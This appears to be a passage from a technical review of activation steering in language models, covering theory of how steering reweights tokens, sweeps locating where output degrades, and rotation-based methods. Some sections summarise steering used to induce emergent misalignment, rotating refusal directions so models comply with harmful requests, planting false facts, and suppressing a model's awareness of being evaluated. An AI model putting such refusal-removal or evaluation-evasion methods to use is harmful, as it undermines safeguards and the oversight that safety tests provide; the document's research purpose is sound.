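Token 2 belongs to the target concept, yet its probability peaks near α = 1 and then falls. The slope of the probability curve shows why:

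rate of change of p_α(z) = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average of M over the steered distribution rises with α because its derivative is the variance of M, which cannot be negative. Each token's probability therefore rises until the average passes that token's log-odds, then falls. Token 2's probability peaks at 0.36 when α ≈ 0.88, where the average reaches the token's log-odds of 1.

The average log-odds M can approach the highest M but never exceed it, so the probability of the token with the highest M keeps rising towards 1, while that of the token with the lowest M keeps falling. The token with the highest M is the one most characteristic of the positive examples compared with the negative ones. It need not be a common word, as with token 1, which was the least likely of the three at the start.

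Tokens outside the target concept have lower log-odds, so they peak at smaller values of α than tokens inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a sign of a useful middle range of α, where steering favours the concept's tokens but has not yet concentrated the probability on a few of them.

The range depends on the prompt, because the peaks depend on the starting probabilities. If token 1 starts at 0.01 and token 3 at 0.79, token 2 peaks at α ≈ 1.69, almost twice as far out. The same coefficient may therefore be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another, even when every activation has the same norm.

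### The concept's total probability

Although individual tokens in the target concept rise and fall, their total, F, only rises. The logarithm of F/(1 − F) grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. In the simplified model, tokens of the target concept have positive log-odds and all others have zero or negative log-odds, so this difference is always positive. Adding it up from 0 to α gives a quantity ν(α), and then

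F(α) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(r + ν(α))})

where r is the logarithm of F/(1 − F) before steering. This is a sigmoid, the same S-shape as tanh apart from shifting and rescaling, so the result agrees with what von Rütte and colleagues observed. The match to a pure sigmoid in α is approximate, because ν need not grow at a constant rate. In the three-token example, its rate starts at 2.33 and approaches 3.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar curve from different assumptions. It assumes that an activation is a weighted sum of nearly orthogonal concept directions, and that a logistic function of the activation gives the probability of each concept. Steering by an amount m then shifts the concept's log-odds by a fixed multiple of m, so its probability is an exact sigmoid function of m. The S-shape is less likely to be an artifact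 of either set of assumptions because both produce it, although both assume that steering has a linear effect on logits.

A concept other than the target loses all its probability at both extremes of α if none of its words has the highest or lowest log-odds, as with the Greek letters above. Park and colleagues (2024) had predicted that the probabilities of other concepts would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to Park's stronger assumptions, which include orthogonal concept directions. They add that experiments based on sampled text could miss the change, because a concept whose words are too rare to appear in the samples will seem constant even as its probability changes.

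The text can be poor even when F is high. In the example at α = 3, the target concept has 99.9 per cent of the probability, but a single token has 91 per cent, so the output may be little more than one word repeated.

### The cost in prediction

For one context, steering increases the cross-entropy on the text the model learned from by

ΔCE(α) = log Σ p(z) e^{αM(z)} − α Σ p(z) M(z)

Its slope is the steered average of M minus the unsteered average, which is zero at α = 0. The slope of that slope is the variance of M. For small α, then,

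ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ Var(M) α²

and over many contexts the variance is an average weighted by how often each context occurs. The curve is U-shaped around zero, so pushing in either direction costs something, but a very small push costs almost nothing.

In the three-token example, the average of M is −0.3 and the average of M² is 1.3, so the variance is 1.3 − 0.09 = 1.21.

| α | Exact increase | Quadratic estimate |
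|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0063 | 0.0061 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 4.69 | 5.45 |
| 5 | 9.21 | 15.1 |

The estimate is good at α = 0.1, 17 per cent too low at α = 1, and far too high at α = 5. By α = 5, the exact curve is almost a straight line with a slope of about 2.3.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues stress that the quadratic law holds only near zero, and say it was unclear whether the trend in the earlier study was meant to be local. Von Rütte and colleagues fitted their curve to all perplexities below 2,000, a wide range. The two findings are compatible. In the example, the quadratic stays within a fifth of the exact value up to α = 3, where perplexity has risen about a hundredfold, so the two curves could be hard to tell apart in noisy data. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the earlier experiment, because von Rütte and colleagues steered between 8 and 32 layers at once and rescaled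 each activation to its original norm after adding the vector.

The same push also changes the output more where the variance is large, which happens when several tokens are plausible and their log-odds differ, as at the start of a sentence. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on one token, so the variance is close to zero and a moderate push changes little. This may be part of the reason Izawa and colleagues saw multiple-choice scores hold steady while open-ended answers degraded, since a confident model puts most of its probability on one answer letter.

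### What normalisation changes at very large strengths

As steering strength increases, cross-entropy grows without limit in the simplified model but levels off in a real transformer, because the transformer has normalisation steps that the simplified model leaves out.

Suppose the vector enters the residual stream at some middle layer. At the last layer, the stream at each steered position is the sum

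h + αv + R(α)

where h is the activation before steering, αv is the push, which the running sum carries forward, and R(α) is the combined output of all the later layers. Because each of those layers works on a normalised copy of the stream, its output stays below a fixed size however large α becomes. As α increases, only αv keeps growing.

For example, suppose that h and R(α) together never exceed a length of 300. A push of length 1,000 then leaves the final stream within 18 degrees of v, and a push of length 30,000 leaves it within 0.6 degrees. One more normalisation step comes before the decoder and keeps only the stream's direction, which by now is almost exactly that of v. Writing LN for this step, the logits approach

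W · LN(v) as α → +∞, and W · LN(−v) as α → −∞

Neither limit depends on the prompt, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked. Increasing α further does not change these probabilities, so cross-entropy reaches a plateau.

If a method steers every generated token, the model therefore approaches a point, as strength increases, where it draws each token from the same distribution regardless of the preceding text. Greedy decoding will then repeat one token indefinitely, while sampling will produce a random sequence of tokens, perhaps related to the concept but without grammar. Both resemble the collapsed outputs that researchers report. This limit does not apply at positions that receive no vector, so Activation Addition, which changes only the first few positions of the prompt, can use very large coefficients without reaching it.

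### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, ranging in size from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, to Qwen3 8B. The others came from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. The researchers steered towards twelve concepts, including evil, joy, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine.

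To check how individual tokens' probabilities rise and fall, they fixed a prompt and tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most peaked at a smaller α and then declined, while a few kept rising. The pattern held when they used only ten examples per side, steered only the last token, or replaced the random negative examples with opposites of the concept. Many of the top tokens at α = 200 clearly belonged to the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics.

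Two results fit the simplified model less well. Steering early layers raised the probability of tokens that were less often related to the concept. The tokens that became most likely at large α were generally not those with the most extreme log-odds, except when the final layer was steered. That exception makes sense because a vector added at the final layer goes almost straight to the decoder, as in the simplified model.

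The evidence for the predicted sigmoid is weaker. The experiment used 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at each strength, and a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, assessed whether the concept was present. The main text describes the results as mostly sigmoidal, and the appendix says the prediction was "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, erratic in early layers, and less consistent for Llama 2 than for other models.

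In some of the failures, a dash or a full stop displaced the concept's words as the most likely token over a range of α. The outputs degenerated, and the concept became less frequent before recovering at higher strengths. This cannot happen in the simplified model, where only the concept's own tokens can have positive log-odds. Real positive and negative examples, however, can differ in style as well as subject. In the main tests, the positive examples were short first-person sentences about the concept, while the negative ones were responses to an empty prompt. Punctuation may be more common in the positive examples, in which case the steering vector would promote it along with the concept.

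The judge caused other dips. Its original prompt accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early peak. A stricter prompt with examples of what not to count removed most of that peak.

The cross-entropy results are the most convincing. On a million tokens of web text from FineWeb, every model's cross-entropy followed the U-shape around α = 0 and leveled off at large positive and negative α. In a separate test with the evil vector, MMLU scores fell as α increased.

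### Whether steering necessarily degrades a model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from the U-shape that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". In the simplified model, this follows from perfect training. If a model already matches its data exactly, any change to its predictions makes them worse on that data, whether the change comes from a steering vector, a random vector or further training on other text. The proof therefore does not show any harm specific to steering. Real models do not fit their data perfectly, so a small push in the right direction could in principle improve them slightly. The FineWeb curves suggest that the vectors in these experiments produced no noticeable improvement.

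The conclusion also depends on how performance is measured, because steering is meant to change the model's predictions. In the alphabet example, steering an uppercase context at α = 1 produces flawless lowercase text, but perplexity on the original, mostly uppercase continuations rises from 4.5 to 52. By the paper's measure, this is severe degradation, even if lowercase text was the goal.

A small increase in cross-entropy does not guarantee good text. The theorems cover only the next token after an undisturbed context, so they leave out mistakes that build up over a long answer. The decoder in the simplified model also works equally well on every activation, so steering can do damage only by reweighting tokens. *Why Steering Works* (2026) instead attributes the decline in usefulness mainly to steering that pushes activations outside the region from which the model can generate valid text.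 The simplified model has no such region, so it cannot test this explanation.

The theory describes how degradation grows with steering strength but doesn't give the strength at which output becomes unacceptable. The variance that determines how fast degradation grows depends on the vector, the layer, the model and the text. Doubling the length of v doubles every log-odds and quadruples the degradation at a given α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues outline a way to use these results to choose α, but it still requires measuring each model. Von Rütte and colleagues recorded the largest strengths that kept perplexity below 10, using the best settings for each concept. These ranged from 2 to 12 in Llama 2 Chat and from 32 to 256 in the base version of Mistral.

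## Where degradation begins in experiments

Researchers find the coefficient at which a model's output starts to degrade by running a sweep. They steer the model on the same prompts at a series of coefficients and score the output at each one. A sweep can locate three points. The first measurable loss is the lowest coefficient at which a quality score falls below its unsteered value. The peak is the coefficient at which the desired behaviour scores highest. Collapse begins at the coefficient where most outputs become repetitive, meaningless or unrelated to the prompt. People who say steering "breaks" at some coefficient may mean any of these points.

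### Loss, peak and collapse

Output can collapse at strengths only a little above those where the vector starts to have an effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines whether steering can produce emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that models sometimes acquire from narrow training. The researchers added mean-difference vectors at layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B and gave it the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. At α = 1, every answer passed the coherence threshold of 50 out of 100, but only one met the criterion for misalignment. At α = 3, only 63 answers (20 per cent) passed the coherence threshold, and at α = 5 only four did. If there is a range of α where these vectors work and the output stays coherent, it probably lies between 1 and 3. Steering sixteen layers at once probably narrows this range, because the added vectors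 accumulate in the residual stream.

The peak in the target behaviour is harder to locate, and some sweeps have none. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model towards seven "question modes" using sparse-autoencoder features. The score for matching the target mode rose with α in all seven, while the score for fluency and format fell at large α. In other work, the behaviour declines. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) prints an answer produced at α = 2.5 that consists almost entirely of words like "it", "just" and "right". Its coherence score dropped by 90 points and its trait score by almost 10.

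In the simplified model of the previous section, the target concept's total probability never falls as steering strength increases. A falling behaviour score therefore often means the text has become too garbled for the judge to recognise the behaviour. Whether a sweep shows a peak depends partly on the largest strength tested and on how the judge scores garbled text.

Some studies report the maximum of a combined score, which usually occurs at a lower strength than the peak of the behaviour. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of its scores, an average that one low value pulls down sharply. The concept score tended to rise with strength, but beyond a certain range fluency and instruction following fell noticeably, so the combined score was highest at moderate strengths. Suppose a vector scores 60 for the trait and 80 for coherence at one strength,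 and 80 and 40 at a higher one. The harmonic mean falls from about 69 to 53 even though the trait score rises.

### From single examples to sweeps

The earliest results give only a rough idea of where collapse begins. Of the two wedding vectors in Turner and colleagues' work, one produced coherent text at +1 and the other produced nonsense at +100, a hundredfold gap. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* recounts that they also steered GPT-2 with a vector from the word "worst" and measured perplexity on Yelp reviews. Perplexity rose on positive reviews and fell on negative ones, so whether steering appeared to harm the model depended on which reviews they used.

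Panickssery and colleagues mostly reported small multipliers such as −1, 0 and +1. In 2024, von Rütte and colleagues tested 31 strengths, which gave a much more detailed curve. In 2025, *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* applied the contrastive method to the Llama 3 Instruct models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using strengths from −10 to +10. The researchers stopped there because the models produced gibberish at greater magnitudes.

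In one experiment, researchers asked models multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty, corrigibility and power-seeking, and counted how often they chose the answer that showed the trait. In the 8B model, steered at layer 15, this share rose until the steering strength reached +2, then declined. In the 70B model, steered at layer 29, it rose up to +6. The researchers attribute the decline to the model breaking down, so even multiple-choice scores can peak when steering stops the model from giving a usable answer.

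These peaks come from test questions of the same kind as those used to build the vectors. The researchers also wrote 540 questions in the style of ordinary user prompts and had Llama 3 70B judge the answers. The vectors made no obvious difference to behaviour on these questions at any strength, but coherence still fell as strength increased, so there may be no operating window for such prompts.

### The first loss depends on the test

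The 8B model's perplexity was already worse on almost all the topics tested at a strength of 1, below the strength at which steering had its greatest effect on behaviour. The researchers measured perplexity by having the steered model score answers that the unsteered model had written, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that the steered model's own answers are worse.

On MMLU, by contrast, steering at +2 with vectors built from 89 examples raised the 8B model's average score by 3.7 per cent relative to the baseline. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) also raises the possibility that very weak steering briefly improves capabilities, perhaps by acting as helpful noise.

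Steering can also harm performance on some tasks more than others. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge arguments by their logical form, whether or not the conclusion is believable. The best strengths were about 0.4 to 0.6, where fluency, as measured by perplexity, fell little. Output degraded significantly from 0.8, so the margin for error was small. On a multilingual version of MMLU, scores on factual knowledge fell sharply as steering suppressed the content of the arguments, while scores on formal logic often held up better.

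In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) defines the first loss statistically. The study uses contrastive vectors for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj picks a layer by behavioural effect alone, then tries coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. A coefficient is acceptable if accuracy drops by no more than a set budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). The test uses the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, so a coefficient passes only if there is strong evidence that the drop is within budget. Raj then takes the acceptable coefficient with the largest behavioural effect and tests it unchanged on new questions.

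On the new questions, 37.5 per cent of the selected nonzero settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the 1-point budget. The share was 72.7 per cent with a 3-point budget and 76.8 per cent with a 5-point budget.

These figures don't mean that most of the settings chosen under the 1-point budget lower accuracy by more than a point. Suppose steering turns 2 per cent of answers from right to wrong and another 2 per cent from wrong to right. Average accuracy stays the same, but with 1,500 questions the standard error of the change is √(0.04/1,500), or about half a point. The lower end of the confidence interval is then about one point below zero, so a harmless setting can easily fail. The procedure also favours the strongest acceptable coefficient, which is likely to be near the limit and may have passed the first time by luck. Benchmarks of this size can't rule out losses much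 smaller than 1 point.

Raj also ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured language modelling on WikiText-2. Settings that passed the three protected benchmarks could still degrade other capabilities, and their effects carried over unevenly to free-form answers.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

Most sweeps cover a handful of traits, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025; first posted as *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* and revised in January 2026) covered 50 behaviours in five groups: personas such as pirates and vegans, personality traits such as extraversion, misaligned behaviours such as deception, formatting habits such as capital letters, and imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak combined 20 questions with five prompts that asked for the behaviour and five that asked for its opposite or for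 neutral behaviour, giving 200 examples. They added the difference-of-means vector from these examples at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance.

On average, the trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Output quality had therefore already dropped measurably at the coefficient with the best trait score.

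These points varied with the kind of behaviour. Personas and formatting habits reached the highest trait scores, at modest coefficients. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier. Public figures did worst and lost quality early. A minority of traits, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering.

Another comparison in the same paper ranks the groups differently. Steering averages 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for personas, even though personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier in the sweep. The two analyses probably used different coefficients or prompts. Public figures come last in both, with an average of 51.4. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model speaks but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate Curie. They steered only at layer 15, and another layer might suit some of these behaviours better.

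They also tested whether the separation between the positive and negative examples predicts how well a behaviour can be steered, but across the 50 behaviours its correlation with the average trait score was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. The test provides little evidence about where degradation begins. The paper describes separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples. If it was a difference in activations, a behaviour with a larger separation also has a longer vector, so a smaller coefficient gives the same push. The behaviour could therefore peak and collapse at smaller coefficients without its average trait score changing much.

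Building a steering vector from more examples seems to allow stronger steering, although the published curves for this cover only one persona, the vegan. With few examples, the trait score peaked at a low coefficient, whereas with more it kept rising and quality collapsed at a higher coefficient. Bas and Novak also report that the separation shrank as they added examples. The same coefficient then moves the activation a shorter distance, which makes the result harder to interpret.

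A simple noise model shows how much this matters. If d is the length of the true difference between the classes, s the typical length of the noise in a single pair, and n the number of pairs, the length of the averaged vector is roughly

‖v‖ ≈ √(d² + s²/n)

With d = 10 and s = 20, a vector from one pair has a length of about 22.4, and one from 100 pairs about 10.2. Part of the higher tolerance therefore comes from the vector being shorter. But both vectors contain the same useful component of length 10, so at any given α they move the activation equally far towards the behaviour. The vector from one pair also adds a lot of noise. On this account, extra examples widen the operating window by reducing this noise.

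The MMLU results for Llama 3 fit this account. At a strength of +2, vectors from a single example cut the score by 30.7 per cent in the 8B model and 60.0 per cent in the 70B model. With vectors from five examples, the 8B model's score rose by 3.2 per cent and the 70B model's fell by 9.0 per cent. Using up to 89 examples changed these figures little.

### Comparisons with prompting

Bas and Novak report an average coherence of 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for their two prompted models. The steering averages may overstate the degradation at practical strengths, because they may include coefficients that nobody would use. Bas and Novak describe the figures as aggregates "across all trials" and do not say which coefficients those trials used.

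If the average covers every coefficient in the sweep, it was bound to be low. For example, if coherence fell in a straight line from 88 at a coefficient of 1 to zero at 20, it would average 44, even though the weakest setting did no damage. An average like this can't show how steering at a sensible coefficient compares with prompting.

The trait scores suggest otherwise, because an average of 90.8 for personality traits is hard to get from a sweep in which the trait declines over much of the range. At least that average may therefore come from selected coefficients. If the coherence average also comes from coefficients selected for the best trait score, 49.3 is the actual average coherence at the peak. Both explanations are consistent with the paper, so the gap between 49.3 and 88 is weak evidence about well-tuned steering.

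Comparing steering methods at the same coherence is fairer because their strengths can be in different units. Heyman and Vandeputte choose a target coherence and run a binary search for the coefficient that reaches it, between 0 and 10. They raise the coefficient if the output is more coherent than the target and lower it if not. They then estimate the trait score at exactly the target by interpolating between the results with the nearest coherence above and below it.

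*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer generates contrasting examples only to find the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, then optimises a value for each feature, so it does not use contrastive steering vectors. The study tested 14 instructions, such as "be funny" or "be concise", on 171 MMLU questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and GPT-4o-mini scored behaviour and coherence on five-point scales.

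| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

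Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Prompting did no harm, but it had very little effect. In the 70B model it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, so the model stayed coherent partly because its answers barely changed. Several of the instructions had little room to improve the answers, because academic questions already elicit professional and analytical prose.

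Auto Steer did the most damage where the instruction suited the questions least. Steering the 8B model towards humour cut its accuracy to 32.2 per cent and its coherence to 1.4. Some of the lost accuracy came from formatting errors, because an answer without the required tag counted as wrong. Sprejer and colleagues tested each model only at the tool's default strength. A lower setting might have kept much of the effect with less damage.

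### Whether larger models have a narrower window

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, argues that steering may stop working as models improve. A model can recover from a weak push, while a strong one makes it incoherent. The range between them could shrink as models become more capable, and eventually disappear. The author worries especially about safety tests that use steering to stop a model from recognising that it is being evaluated.

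In the post's main experiment, the author tried to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes answer "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The author had Claude build a steering vector by subtracting the activation at "hawk" from the one at "owl" in otherwise identical sentences. At each steering strength, the author recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how well the model did on five simple Python problems. Over a range of strengths, the smaller models gave the wrong answer and could still write code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they called the bird an owl.

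The author found a similar pattern with two more factual questions, on geography and the planets, but tested them only on the three smallest models. Three facts and five coding problems are very little evidence for a trend. In the comments, the author suggests that planting a specific false fact may be unusually hard, and that larger models may store facts more redundantly.

The reweighting formula of the previous section gives another reason why facts may be a special case. In the simplified model, a false answer overtakes the true one when

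α > log( p(true) / p(false) ) / ( M(false) − M(true) )

where p is the probability before steering and M the log-odds of each answer in the contrasting examples. Suppose the difference in M is 2. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and the false one 0.001 changes its answer at α ≈ 3.4. A more confident model, with 0.999 and 0.00001, needs α ≈ 5.8. If larger models are surer of the fact, the lower edge of the window moves up even if the upper edge stays in place. A request for a cheerful tone meets no such resistance, since many wordings are acceptable to begin with.

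*Steering Awareness* (2025) also steers models towards wrong answers, using 150 factual questions. At a strength of 32, the highest tested, 55 per cent of the answers from Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. A fairly large model can therefore break down, but this result alone does not show whether a smaller one would tolerate stronger steering.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, compared the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Contrastive steering had less effect on refusal in the larger models, and subtracting the vector had more effect than adding it at every size. They measured how often the model chose a matching answer, which helps show how strong steering must be to have an effect. If larger models need stronger steering and can also tolerate it, the range of usable strengths moves higher but doesn't disappear.

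The sweep in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* supports this reading. Its curve for Llama 3 70B looked like the 8B curve stretched sideways. The 70B model reached the same peak effect at a strength of +6 instead of +2, and it broke down less at high strengths. On the 540 user-style questions, the 8B model's coherence also fell much faster than the 70B model's.

The same paper's coherence scores support its claim that larger models resist degradation better, but its MMLU results do not. At +2, with vectors from 89 examples, the 70B model lost 8.4 per cent of its baseline score, while the 8B model gained 3.7 per cent. Stronger steering does not easily explain the difference, since +2 is well below the 70B model's behavioural peak.

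Auto Steer gives some support to the view that larger models are more robust. Sprejer and colleagues warn that the default steering strength may not be equally strong in the two Llama models, but it raised the behaviour score by similar amounts, 0.56 in the 8B model and 0.48 in the 70B model. Coherence fell by 2.33 in the 8B model and by 1.05 in the 70B model. The two models come from different Llama releases, so size may not be the only cause.

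These results give little reason to expect the window to narrow with model size for every kind of behaviour. For traits and styles, larger models seem to need larger coefficients and to remain coherent at them. The evidence for narrowing is stronger for well-known facts, but it comes from very few questions. None of these comparisons includes a model larger than 70 billion parameters, and the 70B models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models of moderate size still degrade under strong uniform steering, as Herbster and colleagues found in Qwen3.6-27B.

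### Reported onset points

The table lists results for which the model, layer and unit are clear. The first three rows show where the steered behaviour peaks, and the others show output quality falling.

| Source | Model | Layer | Unit of strength | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* | Llama 3 8B | 15 | Raw coefficient | Peak share of trait-matching answers | +2 |
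| *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* | Llama 3 70B | 29 | Raw coefficient | Peak share of trait-matching answers | +6 |
| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | Raw coefficient | Peak trait score | Low to moderate, in a sweep from 1 to 20 |
| Izawa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | Raw coefficient | Coherence of one humorous answer | 78 at 0, 46 at 1, 11 at 1.5 |
| *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* | Qwen3.5-27B | 0–15 | Coefficient on mean-difference vectors | Share of answers scoring above 50 for coherence | 100% at 1, 20% at 3, 1% at 5 |
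| Jeong | Llama-3.2 3B (base) | All | Fraction of residual-stream norm | Perplexity | 15 at 0.005, 1,870 at 0.05 |

The two Llama 3 rows are the easiest to compare, because they share a data set, a method and a measure. Bas and Novak steered a similar model at the same layer, but they built their vectors from different examples and scored free-form answers, so a coefficient of 2 in their sweep may be a weaker or stronger push than +2 in the first row. In the first four rows, one unit of α is nominally one gap between the positive and negative examples. But the gaps differ, because the Llama 3 vectors come from the last token of a multiple-choice answer, while Izawa and colleagues averaged over a whole response. The Qwen3.5-27B row shows how quickly coherence falls in one set-up, and its coefficients don't carry over to studies that steer a single layer. Jeong's unit accounts for the norm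 of the activations, but that experiment also steered every layer, and a push of 0.05 at one layer would be much milder.

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* found an inflection in perplexity near a steering scale of 40 for every method it compared, and suggests that this may be a universal threshold. The value is also hard to transfer, because it is an average over three steering tasks and a model with longer activations would probably reach the inflection at a larger scale.

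Raj expresses each push as a fraction of the average activation norm at its layer, which would put single-layer results on a common scale. If the vectors for Llama 3 70B were a third as long as those for the 8B model, relative to each model's activations, +6 on the 70B model would be the same relative push as +2 on the 8B model. The larger model would then only appear to tolerate stronger steering.

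## Whether length or direction causes the damage

Adding a steering vector to an activation turns it towards the vector and usually lengthens it, and either change could degrade the text. Some researchers suspect the added length, so they rotate activations instead. They argue that a concept such as truthfulness corresponds to a direction in activation space, so changing the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. Addition also changes the norm, by an amount that varies between tokens, and they argue that this can take activations outside the range the model normally handles. They therefore expect that rotating an activation towards the steering vector at constant norm will have the same effect on behaviour and do less harm to the text.

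Supporters of this argument point to the model's normalisation steps, which make direction more important than length. But those steps also remove any extra length before the activation reaches the next layer, so it is not obvious how the length could do harm.

### Angular Steering

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within a fixed plane. To control refusal, they ran a model on 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations after each normalisation step. They took the difference vector most similar to all the others, scaled it to length 1, and used it as the plane's first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, is the direction along which the refusal direction varies most from layer to layer, adjusted to be perpendicular to b₁.

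If p is the part of h that lies in the plane, the method replaces p with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ from b₁:

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

The rest of h does not change, so the norm stays the same. Vu and Nguyen tested angles in 10-degree steps around the circle in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As the angle changed, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing, though the effect was weakest in Gemma-2-9B-it. Scores on shortened versions of six benchmarks mostly did not drop, whatever the angle.

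Those results come from an adaptive variant, which rotates only activations that already point partly towards refusal. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, the models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent, but the two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles. They also answered some English prompts with refusals in Chinese or other languages. The rotation kept the length of the activations constant, so extra length can't explain these failures.

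The fixed plane also limits how far an activation can move. If h has a norm of 100 and p a length of 15, the activation's cosine similarity with b₁ cannot exceed 0.15, and it can move a distance of at most 30. Some of the method's stability may come from moving activations less.

Vu and Nguyen compared rotation in their plane with rotation in the plane that contains the activation and b₁, where the whole activation turns. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perplexity across all angles averaged 2.1 in their plane, with a maximum of 2.7, and 4.8 in the other, with a maximum of 33.5. The unsteered model scored 2.6. They attribute the difference to unrelated features in the second plane, though the activation also moves farther there, which may contribute. Both rotations preserve the norm, so under either explanation the extra damage comes from the change in direction.

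They also tuned both adaptive rotation and addition, and found that the two had identical scores in all six models on HarmBench, which here measured how often a model complied with harmful requests. This is unsurprising because both methods worked in the plane of the activation and the refusal direction, where addition followed by normalisation amounts to a rotation. The advantage of rotation here is that it is easier to tune, because it uses one angle between 0 and 360 degrees instead of an unbounded coefficient for each layer.

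Angular Steering provides little evidence about whether the norm of the residual stream matters, because Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalised copy that goes into each attention or feed-forward block, not the stream itself.

### Spherical Steering

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the whole activation along the shortest path towards the steering direction. If θ is the angle between h and the unit steering vector s, and t is the fraction of that angle to cover, then

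h′ = ‖h‖ [ sin((1 − t)θ) · h/‖h‖ + sin(tθ) · s ] / sin θ

At t = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at t = 1 it points along s. An activation that starts 84 degrees from s is 42 degrees from it at t = 0.5. A gate sets t for each token and leaves some tokens unsteered.

You et al. tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the table, the multiple-choice score is the average of three accuracy measures. The open-ended score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers.

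| Model | Method | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unsteered | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Contrastive Activation Addition | 40.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Unsteered | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Contrastive Activation Addition | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Spherical Steering | 51.6 | 77.8 |

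Constant norm may not be the reason for these large gains, because the additive method had no gate. When You and colleagues removed the gate in Qwen, the open-ended score fell sharply once the strength setting passed 0.6. With the gate, it held steady up to the maximum of 1. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the gated rotation to compare steering directions, and warns that some of its results also mix the effect of rotation with that of the gate.

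Another experiment by You and colleagues is evidence that a constant norm does not protect the text. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 24, raising the strength setting from 0.5 to 1 while the norm stayed the same. Accuracy on the main multiple-choice measure rose from 33.9 to 46.2 per cent, and the share of truthful open-ended answers rose from 59.2 to 96.9 per cent. But the share of informative answers fell from 91.7 to 11.7 per cent. Many of the uninformative answers may have been evasive rather than garbled, since an answer that commits to nothing can still count as truthful, but they had still lost most of their use.

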